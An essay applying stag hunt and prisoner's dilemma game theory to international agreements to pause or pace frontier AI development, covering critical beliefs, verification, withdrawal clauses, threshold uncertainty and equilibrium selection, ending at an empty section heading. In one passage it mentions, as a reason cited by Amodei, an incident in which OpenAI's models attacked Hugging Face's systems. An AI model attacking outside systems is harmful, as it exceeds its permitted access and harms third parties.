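# Why a verified agreement to hold back AI could still fail: evidence from the stag hunt game

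## The stag hunt and what verification leaves unsettled

In game theory, the stag hunt is a simplified description of a situation in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Everyone does best if all cooperate, but cooperating alone brings the worst result, so a player has reason to cooperate only if the others seem likely to. Political scientists have used the game to think about arms control since at least the 1970s, and some researchers now apply it to proposed agreements to slow, limit or pause AI development. Under such an agreement, cooperating means restraint, and the alternative is racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible.

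Restraint could still fail even if every party would rather see everyone hold back than see everyone race, and each can check what the others are doing. In a stag hunt, each party's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, which may differ from what it sees them doing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that restraint need not fail under these conditions. They consider a race between the United States and China to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think such a race would be so dangerous that each state would join it only if it expected the other to, and they conclude that states can avoid the race by setting up a system to verify each other's compliance.

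### The game and the critical belief

The stag hunt gets its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). A group of men set out to catch a deer, and each knows that he must stay at his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases and catches it, and cares little that the others have lost their prey. Rousseau imagined that these people hardly thought about the next day, so his hunter abandons the deer through lack of foresight.

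The modern game drops that assumption. *The Stag Hunt*, by the philosopher Skyrms (2001), presents a version in which hunting hare earns a hunter 3 whatever the other does, hunting stag together earns each hunter 4, and hunting stag alone earns nothing. Two far-sighted hunters who both prefer stag can still end up hunting hare, because each may doubt that the other will keep hunting stag.

The table below shows the game for two parties to an AI agreement. Each cell gives the payoff to "this party", and the other party faces the same payoffs.

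| | The other party restrains | The other party races |
|---|---|---|
| This party restrains | R = 9 | S = 0 |
| This party races | T = 7 | P = 6 |

The numbers are illustrative. The game is a stag hunt because of their order, with R greater than both T and P, and P greater than S. T can equal P, as it does for Skyrms's hunters, or be slightly greater, as it is here.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, leaving aside strategies that involve chance. If both parties hold back, the payoff to one that switches to racing falls from 9 to 7. If both race, the payoff to one that switches to restraint falls from 6 to 0. Mutual restraint is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because both parties do better under it than under mutual racing.

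It is tempting to stop there and assume that sensible players will pick the equilibrium they both prefer. Several of the early game theorists did expect that, as Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, recount. The trouble is that a party has to choose without being sure of the other. Let $p$ be the probability that it assigns to restraint by the other party. On average, restraint then brings $pR + (1-p)S$ and racing brings $pT + (1-p)P$. Restraint is the better bet when

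$$p(R-T) > (1-p)(P-S).$$

On the left is the loss from racing against a party that restrains, weighted by the chance that the other does restrain. On the right is the loss from restraining against a party that races, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for $p$ gives the critical belief, the lowest probability of cooperation at which cooperating is worthwhile:

$$p^* = \frac{P-S}{(P-S)+(R-T)}.$$

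In the example, the critical belief is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. A party that thinks the other is 70% likely to hold back expects a payoff of 6.3 from restraint and 6.7 from racing. So it races, even though it would prefer mutual restraint and thinks the other will probably hold back. Skyrms's hunters have different payoffs but the same critical belief, 3/(3 + 1).

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a second way of ranking equilibria, called risk dominance. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. At those odds, restraint yields an average of 4.5 in the example and racing yields 6.5, so racing is risk-dominant even though mutual restraint yields more than mutual racing. Racing is risk-dominant whenever the critical belief $p^*$ is above one half. Experimenters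 often report $1-p^*$ instead, which they call the "basin of attraction" of stag. In the example it is 0.25, meaning that restraint is worthwhile only if the chance that the other party will race is at most 25%.

### Where the doubt comes from

Game theorists call this doubt about what others will choose strategic uncertainty. It can arise without bad motives and persist even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a classic article on arms and mistrust between states, listed reasons why a hunter might fear that another would abandon the stag, even though it was that hunter's own first choice. The other might misunderstand the situation, lack self-control when a rabbit appeared, or suspect another member of the group. A hunter who voices such a suspicion makes things worse, because the others then have more reason to fear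 that he will leave.

How much doubt a party can tolerate depends a lot on what happens to it if it holds back alone. Dal Bó and colleagues compare two games that differ only in that payoff. In both, mutual cooperation brings 1, mutual non-cooperation brings 0, and a player who doesn't cooperate while the other does gets −1. If cooperating alone also brings −1, the critical belief (the probability of the other's cooperating above which a player should cooperate) is one third. If it brings −100, the critical belief is about 0.98, so even a 3% chance that the other won't cooperate makes cooperation a mistake.

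People within a state can disagree about the size of S while agreeing on nearly everything else. American officials' argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was largely a disagreement of this kind. Jervis notes that opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

Fear of being the only side to hold back can also lead planners to overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum considered what would happen if Britain built alone, Russia built alone, or both built, but did not mention the case in which neither built. It recommended building because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia did.

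Katzke and Futerman accept that there is a critical belief but argue that it falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens, and that this gap is enormous in a race to superintelligence. This holds only in some cases, because the gap between R and P is not in the formula. If the other party's racing becomes more harmful to a party whether or not that party also races, so that P and S each drop by 3, the gap between the two equilibria doubles from 3 to 6 but the critical belief stays at 0.75. If a party's own racing becomes more dangerous to that party, so that T and P each drop by 3, the critical belief falls to 0.375 and restraint becomes risk-dominant. Katzke and Futerman do argue that a state's own project would endanger it, through loss of control over the system and concentration of power at home. Their conclusion depends on those dangers, and on governments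 believing in them, much more than on how bad a race would be for everyone.

### The contrast with the prisoner's dilemma

Arguments about arms races often start from a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. The payoff order below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

| | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
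|---|---|---|
| Order of payoffs | R above T and P; P above S | T above R above P above S |
| Best choice if the other restrains | Restrain | Race |
| Best choice if the other races | Race | Race |
| Equilibria | Both restrain, or both race | Both race |

If T were 11 instead of 7, the running example would be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone would beat mutual restraint, so a party would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back. In the stag hunt, that certainty would be enough to make it hold back too. Researchers dispute which game describes AI, but the two are more closely related than they appear in the table, because playing a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can turn it into a stag hunt.

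In an example from Skyrms, two cooperators get 3 each per round, two defectors get 2 each, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 1. After every round there is a 60% chance of another. Each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Over the whole game, two conditional cooperators expect 7.5 each and two defectors expect 5 each. When a defector meets a conditional cooperator, the defector expects 7 and the cooperator 4. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt with a critical belief of two thirds, meaning that a player does better by cooperating conditionally only if the other is more than two thirds likely to do the same.

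A conditional cooperator needs to know what the other party did last time. Verification provides that knowledge, so it may be what makes mutual restraint stable. But in the resulting game, mutual racing is stable too, and each party still has to guess which one the other will choose.

### What inspectors can find out

Verification means checking whether a party is doing what it agreed to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses the word for anything that could make one party "justifiably more confident" that another is keeping to the rules, and lists 28 candidate methods. What these methods can establish depends on whether a party wants to know what the other has done, is doing, or will do next.

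Past conduct is the easiest to inspect. Inspectors can interview researchers, search premises under warrant and demand records. Research is hard to do without writing things down, as Scher points out, so a banned project will often leave records.

To check present conduct, an agreement could place auditors inside AI companies, screen their code automatically and monitor how they use their chips, but coverage would be incomplete. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, or the equivalent, to work out around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. This gap may matter less than it seems, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more computing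 power, which is easier to notice.

Verification leaves future conduct unsettled. Some of Scher's methods do address plans. Companies would register certain research before starting it, and employees from several divisions would attest that nothing forbidden was under way or intended. But this is evidence only of what people intend today. Jervis argued that decision makers who sincerely support the present arrangement cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, and that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a state will not form aggressive intentions later.

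A party may be able to leave the agreement without breaking it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects states to want a way out, because their assessment of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than their views in other areas of policy. He recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Under such a clause, a state could comply in full, give notice, and be racing lawfully four months later, and every inspection report up to that day could have been accurate. A fixed expiry date would raise a similar problem, since developers who expected no renewal could spend the remaining time preparing to speed up.

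Suppose inspections leave a party 95% sure that the other is complying today, and it sees a 70% chance that a compliant party will still be complying over the period that matters. It is then about 67% confident of continued restraint, short of the 75% that the example requires. Perfect inspection would raise that confidence only to 70%.

However, this is too pessimistic because it treats restraint as a single choice for the whole period. A party that sees the other leave can start racing again. If it can do so soon enough to raise S from 0 to 4, the critical belief drops to 0.5, so a belief of 0.67 is more than enough. Verification can therefore change the payoffs over time, although Katzke and Futerman describe it as leaving them unchanged. It can shorten the period in which one party restrains alone, but by how much depends on the detection delay. Jervis likewise argued that a state that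 can withstand being cheated for a while can wait to see what others do before it acts, and that inspection makes cooperation now more feasible by relieving immediate worries and giving warning.

Katzke and Futerman also reply that trust would reinforce itself as states watched one another keep the treaty. They may well be right, in which case experience would close the gap between seeing compliance and expecting it. But this is a claim about how people form expectations, and the payoffs alone cannot confirm it. Evidence has to show whether the gap matters in practice, and laboratory experiments give no simple rule. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, notes that players often try for the better outcome at first and frequently drift to the risk-dominant one as they repeat the game. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled the choices of 970 people in eight earlier experiments and then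 ran a new one. They found that risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient to predict what most players would do.

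## Whether restraint on AI is a stag hunt

Restraint on AI is a stag hunt only if each party would rather hold back together than race ahead alone, which puts R above T in the payoff table. If T is higher, restraint is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers who have modelled the race disagree about which payoff is higher, mainly because they disagree about how much the winner would gain.

### The case for a stag hunt

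Katzke and Futerman, who call the stag hunt a "trust dilemma", take their premises from people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. One premise is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, large enough to undermine even a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. Another is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival, with no wish to expand. Without defending these premises, they argue that anyone who accepts them should also accept that trying to win the race would be extremely dangerous.

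They see three dangers in racing alone. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the project could finish. The developers might lose control of a system that, by assumption, could defeat a great power's armed forces, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. If the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same decisive advantage over their own country's institutions. A state benefits from racing alone only if it avoids all three, so T is low.

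The premise about motives matters as much as the dangers. A government that valued dominance for its own sake, or felt sure it could control the system, could accept all the military assumptions and still rank T above R.

In Katzke and Futerman's example table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. If only one state races, the table gives 2 to the state that holds back and 0 to the racer, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other state did. Their text describes a stag hunt, so they presumably meant to give the 2 to the racer and the 0 to the other state. With those payoffs swapped, the critical belief is 1/9, so a state should hold back even if it thinks the other is only 12% likely to do so.

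Another example in the same paper implies a much higher critical belief. In it, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and thinks there is a 90% chance it could control the result. If it holds off, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman say that a state concerned with its survival would go ahead, since a 10% risk is smaller than a 20% risk. If survival counts as 1 and disaster as 0, this is also a stag hunt (R = 1, T = P = 0.9, S = 0). The critical belief is 0.9, so the United States races even though it thinks China is 80% likely to hold back.

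They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". That is right if the critical belief is 1/9. If it is 0.9, each government would have to be at least 90% confident of the other's restraint for as long as it mattered, based on inspections and everything else it knew about the other.

Inspection could also set off a race late in AI development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work. In this model, verification can keep the race stable while neither side is close to AGI. Later, a state that is behind may learn from inspections that its rival is about to succeed. If it expects the loser to get almost nothing, it may deploy an unsafe system of its own first. The paper proposes combining verification with an agreement to share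 the prize, so that losing is less disastrous.

### What decides between the two games

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, work out when each game applies. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI in any case, so restraint in this model means going slower and does not include stopping. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

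- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second, which is also positive because the second country can adopt what the first has built.
- x is the probability that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when the other accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5. When both choose the same pace, each has a chance of 0.5.
- c is the cost to each country if either of them accelerates. It stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

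A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c,$$

and a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game, if c is the larger of the two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. The side that breaks an agreement first becomes somewhat more likely to win, and both sides lose the reduction in risk.

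Abraham and colleagues do not calculate a critical belief, but it follows from their payoffs:

$$p^* = \frac{(0.5-x)(A-B)}{c}.$$

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 20, and in a stag hunt with a critical belief of 0.8 if c is 30. Restraint becomes risk-dominant only when c is above 48. When c is between 24 and 48, a government can believe that it would lose more than it gained by racing alone and still have good reason to race, because it is not sure enough that the other will hold back.

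Despite its title, the report does not estimate any of these quantities, so it cannot show that the actual race is a prisoner's dilemma. It also assumes that both countries assign them the same values, which is doubtful. If Beijing puts c at 30 and Washington puts it at 20, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and if Beijing knows this, it will race too. Unless something else deters them from racing, mutual restraint is stable only if both governments take the danger seriously enough.

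In a second version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, and benefit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. As in Skyrms's repeated game, restraint can last even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is easiest to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the countries benefit more from restraint than from racing while they wait. As arrival becomes more likely, the prize matters more and future benefits from ordinary progress matter less, until the condition for restraint is the same as in the single-round game. An agreement could therefore hold for years and then break down when both sides decide that AGI is close.

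Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, state more firmly that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They assume that each country i tries to maximise

$$U_i = m_i - \psi m_j,$$

where $m_i$ is its own AI capability, $m_j$ is its rival's, and ψ, the "rivalry coefficient", is a positive number for how much it minds the rival's capability. Work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. Each country therefore does as little of it as it can.

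The formula has no term for a catastrophe that would harm both countries. Catalini and colleagues reason that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while the danger from misaligned AI is further off. Some governments may well think this way. But without that danger in the formula, more capability is always better for a country, which leads almost automatically to the conclusion that it will race.

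Adding the danger changes the result. Suppose that racing raises a country's capability by Δ, and that both countries lose c if either races. If its rival holds back, a country gains Δ − c by racing, so it prefers to hold back too when c is larger than Δ. The game is then a stag hunt with a critical belief of Δ/c, the same form as in the RAND model. The rivalry coefficient drops out because a country's own choice does not affect its rival's capability. In both models, the result depends on whether a government thinks the danger created by racing outweighs the advantage of racing alone.

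### What company leaders and staff say they want

In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On July 28, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

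In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one. Nolan also reported experts' view that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

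Most employees did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a count from the day of publication, when 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI company DeepMind had signed. People may have had many reasons for not signing, so these figures are weak evidence of what the majority thought.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step exposes the company to more scrutiny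 but does not by itself slow it down.

Two of his main competitors agreed the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right", according to Brewster (2026) in *'Dario is right'*.

Taken at face value, these statements suggest that the people who made them would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced. That puts R above P, which is true in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would like it even better if only the others slowed down. To tell which game this is, we would have to know what a company or government would do if it were sure that the others were holding back and it had a chance to pull ahead, and we can't learn that from a statement like "we need to pace the frontier".

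Amodei gives a partial answer when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This restraint would keep the leaders in front, so R is higher for them than for a country that the agreement would keep in second place. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

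Amodei also seems to regard falling behind as very dangerous. Shortly before the July statement, he warned of authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones (Willison, 2026). In the game, this danger corresponds to a low S, which raises the critical belief.

The speakers may have had other motives. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help the leading companies keep their position, and a public call for caution might please regulators, customers or worried staff. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, noted that Amodei's essay came days after an Anthropic employee had resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". With such motives, a company could have made these statements whether or not it thought it was in a stag hunt, though that doesn't make them insincere.

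Amodei's account of why he changed his mind may be better evidence. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He now cites AI's growing role in building its successors, and an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If these are his reasons, his estimate of the danger from racing has gone up, and that estimate determines which of the two games applies. Similar events could also change governments' estimates. But company leaders do not speak for governments, and an agreement between states would depend on how governments compared the danger with the advantage.

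### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The models above treat the danger from racing as fixed. In practice, developers advance step by step, and nobody knows which step would go too far. Research on climate negotiations has found that this kind of uncertainty can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose, for example, that ten countries must cut their emissions by 100 units in total to avert a catastrophe that would cost each of them 30. Each unit costs the country that cuts it 1, and no country can cut more than 20. If the other nine have cut 90 units, the tenth will spend 10 to avoid losing 30. If the others have cut nothing, it cannot reach 100 alone, so it cuts nothing. This is a stag hunt with ten players. Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement", because a country that falls short brings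 the catastrophe on itself.

Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150 units, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.3 to the country that makes the cut, but the cut still costs it 1. The stag hunt therefore becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by cutting nothing, whatever the others do, even though each unit cut within that range is worth 3 to the ten countries together.

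Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea in laboratory experiments. In experiments of this type, each member of a group can contribute money from a personal fund. If the group's total falls short of a threshold, a catastrophe occurs and everyone loses money. Barrett and Dannenberg found that when people knew the threshold, collective action to avoid the catastrophe was "virtually assured". Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when people did not know the threshold.

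In the invented example, uncertainty is too great if the range is wider than 30 units. If the range is narrower than that, each unit lowers the risk enough to be worth more than 1 to the country that pays for it. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for a similar threshold of uncertainty in a further experiment. Their results strongly supported the prediction that groups would succeed below it and fail above it.

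Groups still cooperate more under an uncertain threshold than under none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews this research.

AI looks more like the uncertain case, because nobody can name the amount of computing power, or the level of capability, at which developers would lose control. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists could never bring uncertainty about the climate threshold close to zero. There is even less evidence about where the threshold lies for AI, since no comparable catastrophe has happened. A government might reasonably think that one more training run would extend its lead considerably while adding little to the risk.

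But whether the game is a stag hunt depends on the size of the loss as well as on the uncertainty. If each country stood to lose 300 instead of 30, a unit would be worth 3 to the country that paid 1 for it, even if the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150. People who think a race could end in human extinction can therefore see a stag hunt without knowing where the threshold lies. Those who expect serious accidents that countries could recover from are more likely to see a prisoner's dilemma. Both views are common enough that an agreement could easily include parties who hold each.

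### How verification can turn one game into the other

If T is above R, fear of catastrophe will not be enough to sustain an agreement, but verification can be if the other party responds to a breach. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two countries in which each can secretly resume development. The illustrative payoffs are 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for racing alone, 1.0 for mutual racing and 0.6 for holding back alone. They are based on an assumed 10% chance of catastrophe if neither country races, 20% if one does and 40% if both do, and on values for survival and strategic control that Gan chose without evidence. Without monitoring, these payoffs make the pause a prisoner's dilemma.

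Now let d be the probability that the other country discovers a breach in time to respond. If it does, it restarts its own programme, and both countries get 1.0. On average, a secret breach against a country that is holding back then brings

$$3.2(1-d) + 1.0d = 3.2 - 2.2d.$$

This is less than 2.5 if d is above about 32%, so the monitors can miss most breaches and still deter them. At 32%, a country that cheated would get away with it 68% of the time, but it would lose so much if caught that cheating would no longer be worth the risk.

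Detection also helps the country that held back, because restarting in time raises its payoff from 0.6 to 1.0. Gan does not calculate critical beliefs, but they can be calculated from these payoffs. In every row of the table below, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 and mutual racing 1.0. These figures do not subtract the cost of monitoring, which is the same whatever the countries choose.

| Chance of detecting a breach in time | Average payoff from racing alone | Average payoff from holding back alone | Game | Critical belief |
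|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.20 | 0.60 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 35% | 2.43 | 0.74 | Stag hunt | 0.79 |
| 50% | 2.10 | 0.80 | Stag hunt | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1.44 | 0.92 | Stag hunt | 0.07 |

If monitoring is only just good enough to deter cheating, the countries still face a difficult stag hunt. Racing remains risk-dominant until the chance of detection reaches about 42%. Beyond that, better monitoring helps a lot. At 80%, a country will hold back even if it has very little confidence that the other will do the same.

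All this depends on a credible threat to restart. Extreme danger makes an agreement more valuable, but it can also weaken that threat. In Gan's example, the threat is credible because, after the other country breaches the agreement, a country gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait. If the chance of catastrophe with two countries racing were above about 53% instead of 40%, waiting would be better even after a breach. A country could then cheat, expecting the other to be too frightened to respond.

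Gan points out that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even with good monitoring. A country that expects the other to race still does better by racing, unless timely detection is certain. In Gan's example, a government without monitoring does best by racing whatever the other does. Monitoring makes its best choice depend on what it expects the other to do, so verification may create a coordination problem that did not exist before.

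## Why two players may choose the safer, worse outcome

Game theorists have three quite different arguments that players in a game with two equilibria will reach the risk-dominant one. In the running example (R = 9, T = 7, P = 6, S = 0), that is mutual racing. The arguments don't require either party to be hostile or foolish, but they do require strong assumptions. In experiments where pairs of people play stag hunts, the prediction comes true only some of the time.

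### Harsanyi and Selten's forecast

Harsanyi and Selten start from a moment when both players know that they will end up in one of the two equilibria but don't know which. As Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) explain in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, an outside observer then tries to forecast each player's choice. The observer assumes that each player has some belief *p* about the chance that the other will cooperate, and will do whatever is best given that belief. The observer has no information about *p*, so treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

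In the running example, a party restrains only if *p* is above the critical belief of 0.75. A quarter of the possible values lie above it, so the observer forecasts a 25% chance of restraint. The parties can make the same forecast, and each adopts it as its starting belief about the other. With a 25% chance that the other will hold back, restraint has an average payoff of 2.25 and racing has one of 6.25, so both parties race. The same steps lead to racing whenever the critical belief is above one half, and to restraint whenever it is below.

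This way of choosing an equilibrium depends heavily on treating all beliefs as equally likely. An observer who knew the two parties had kept a dozen earlier treaties would hardly give a belief of 0.05 the same weight as one of 0.95. Van Damme and Carlsson themselves thought it had a "somewhat ad hoc character".

Harsanyi and Selten's full theory ranks payoff dominance above risk dominance, so two parties in a stag hunt should choose mutual restraint. One argument for that ranking is that players who could talk would persuade each other to choose the better equilibrium, and because both know this, they can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. They describe a bet that wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both people do best if both accept, but accepting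 has a positive expected value only if the other person is more than 90% likely to accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe many people would hesitate even if they could talk first.

### Knowing a fact and knowing that the other knows it

A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) showed that two players can have many of these levels of knowledge and still behave very differently from players who have common knowledge.

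In a rough version of his game, with invented numbers, two players in different places each choose between a safe action and a joint action. Conditions are usually bad, and then both should choose the safe action. Occasionally they are good, and then the safe action earns nothing, while the joint action earns each player 1 if both choose it. A player who chooses the joint action alone loses 2.

Only Ann can see whether conditions are good. If they are, her computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. His computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Ann and Bob each see nothing of the exchange except how many messages their own computer has sent.

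If Bob hears nothing, he assumes that conditions are bad, as they usually are, and plays safe. Suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply. There was a 1% chance that her message would get lost, and a 0.99% chance that it would arrive and Bob's reply would get lost. It is therefore slightly more likely than not that Bob has heard nothing and will play safe. Ann would lose 2 by choosing the joint action if Bob has heard nothing, and gain at most 1 if he has received her message, so she plays safe as well.

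Bob then faces the same problem one step later. If he has confirmed and heard nothing back, Ann probably never got his confirmation, in which case she will play safe. The same argument applies to any number of messages. After ten messages, both players know that conditions are good, and each knows that the other knows, but they still choose as if no message had arrived.

Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, and most people who had received several confirmations would probably go ahead. To reach his conclusion, the players have to follow every step of the argument and be certain that the other is doing so too. But the result doesn't depend on the odd details of the computers. *Faulty Communication* extends it to messages with more realistic timing, and to groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

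Something similar could happen with inspections. Two governments might each have an accurate report that the other is complying, but not know how the other interpreted the report it received or whether the other expects to be believed.

### When each side has its own estimate of the payoffs

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) applies this kind of reasoning to doubt about payoffs. In a global game, the payoffs come at random from a range of possible games, and each player privately observes them with a small error. This is a fairly natural description of two governments that have separately estimated how much they would gain by racing alone.

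In the running example, suppose neither government knows T exactly. Each has a private estimate that is off by at most 0.1, and both know that T could lie anywhere in a wide range that extends past 9. If T is above 9, it exceeds R and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so a government with an estimate above 9 races no matter what it expects the other to do.

A government whose estimate is exactly 9 thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. The other will race if its estimate is higher, so the chance that it races is at least 50%. At even odds, restraint brings 4.5 and racing 7.5, and restraint compares even worse if the other is more likely to race. This government therefore races. A government whose estimate is just below 9 also races, because the other's estimate is nearly as likely to be above 9. The threshold above which governments race is now slightly lower,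 and the same reasoning applies to a government just below it. The threshold keeps falling until it reaches 3, where restraint and racing both bring 4.5 at even odds.

If T is 7, both governments race, even though both are certain that T is well below 9 and that they are in a stag hunt. A government that estimates T at 7 knows that the other's estimate could be as high as 7.2. A government with an estimate of 7.2 would have to allow for a rival with an estimate of 7.4, and ten such steps lead from 7 to 9. Both governments know that they are in a stag hunt, but this isn't common knowledge.

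Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in games with two players and two actions, this process leaves only the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink towards zero. The process can also favour restraint. If the range includes payoffs that would make a government hold back even if the other raced, the same reasoning extends from those payoffs to less favourable ones, and both governments restrain whenever the critical belief is below one half.

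The size of the errors hardly matters, as long as they are small and private. If both governments read the same published estimate of T, neither has to wonder what the other has seen, and both equilibria remain possible. The proof also assumes that players know how large the errors can be and follow the reasoning through every step. With more players or actions, small private errors still leave a single outcome, but *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* reports that the outcome may depend on fine details of the errors.

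### Rare mistakes in a large population

The players in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) do not need such powers of reasoning. In their population, the action that is currently doing better spreads. Occasionally a player switches actions at random, which the model treats as a mutation. Because mutations never stop, they can always knock the population out of an equilibrium, even one that no player would leave on purpose. Yildiz describes such an equilibrium as not "stochastically stable" in the lecture slides *Learning*.

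This favours the risk-dominant equilibrium because fewer people have to slip to reach it than to leave it. Suppose 100 people keep meeting in pairs to play the running example. Cooperation is the better choice as long as at least 75% of them cooperate, so if everyone is cooperating, about 25 people must slip at once to tip the group into racing. If everyone is racing, about 75 must slip at once to tip it back. If each person has a 1% chance of slipping in any round, 25 simultaneous slips are about 10<sup>100</sup> times as likely as 75. Over a long enough time, the group will race in almost every round. Peyton Young published a related model in the same year, in which players respond to a sample of what others have done recently, and it also favours the equilibrium that is harder to leave.

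"Long enough" can be very long, however. In this example, the chance of 25 slips in the same round is around one in 10<sup>27</sup>, so a group that began by cooperating would keep cooperating for longer than any treaty has lasted. A small group can switch much sooner, since fewer people have to slip. The result also requires slips in both directions to be about equally common. If people stuck in the worse equilibrium sometimes cooperate deliberately, hoping others will follow, the group may return to cooperation far more easily than the model implies.

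The model describes a large population whose members meet at random, so it fits customs that develop among many companies or laboratories better than it fits a single negotiation between two governments.

### What pairs of people did in early experiments

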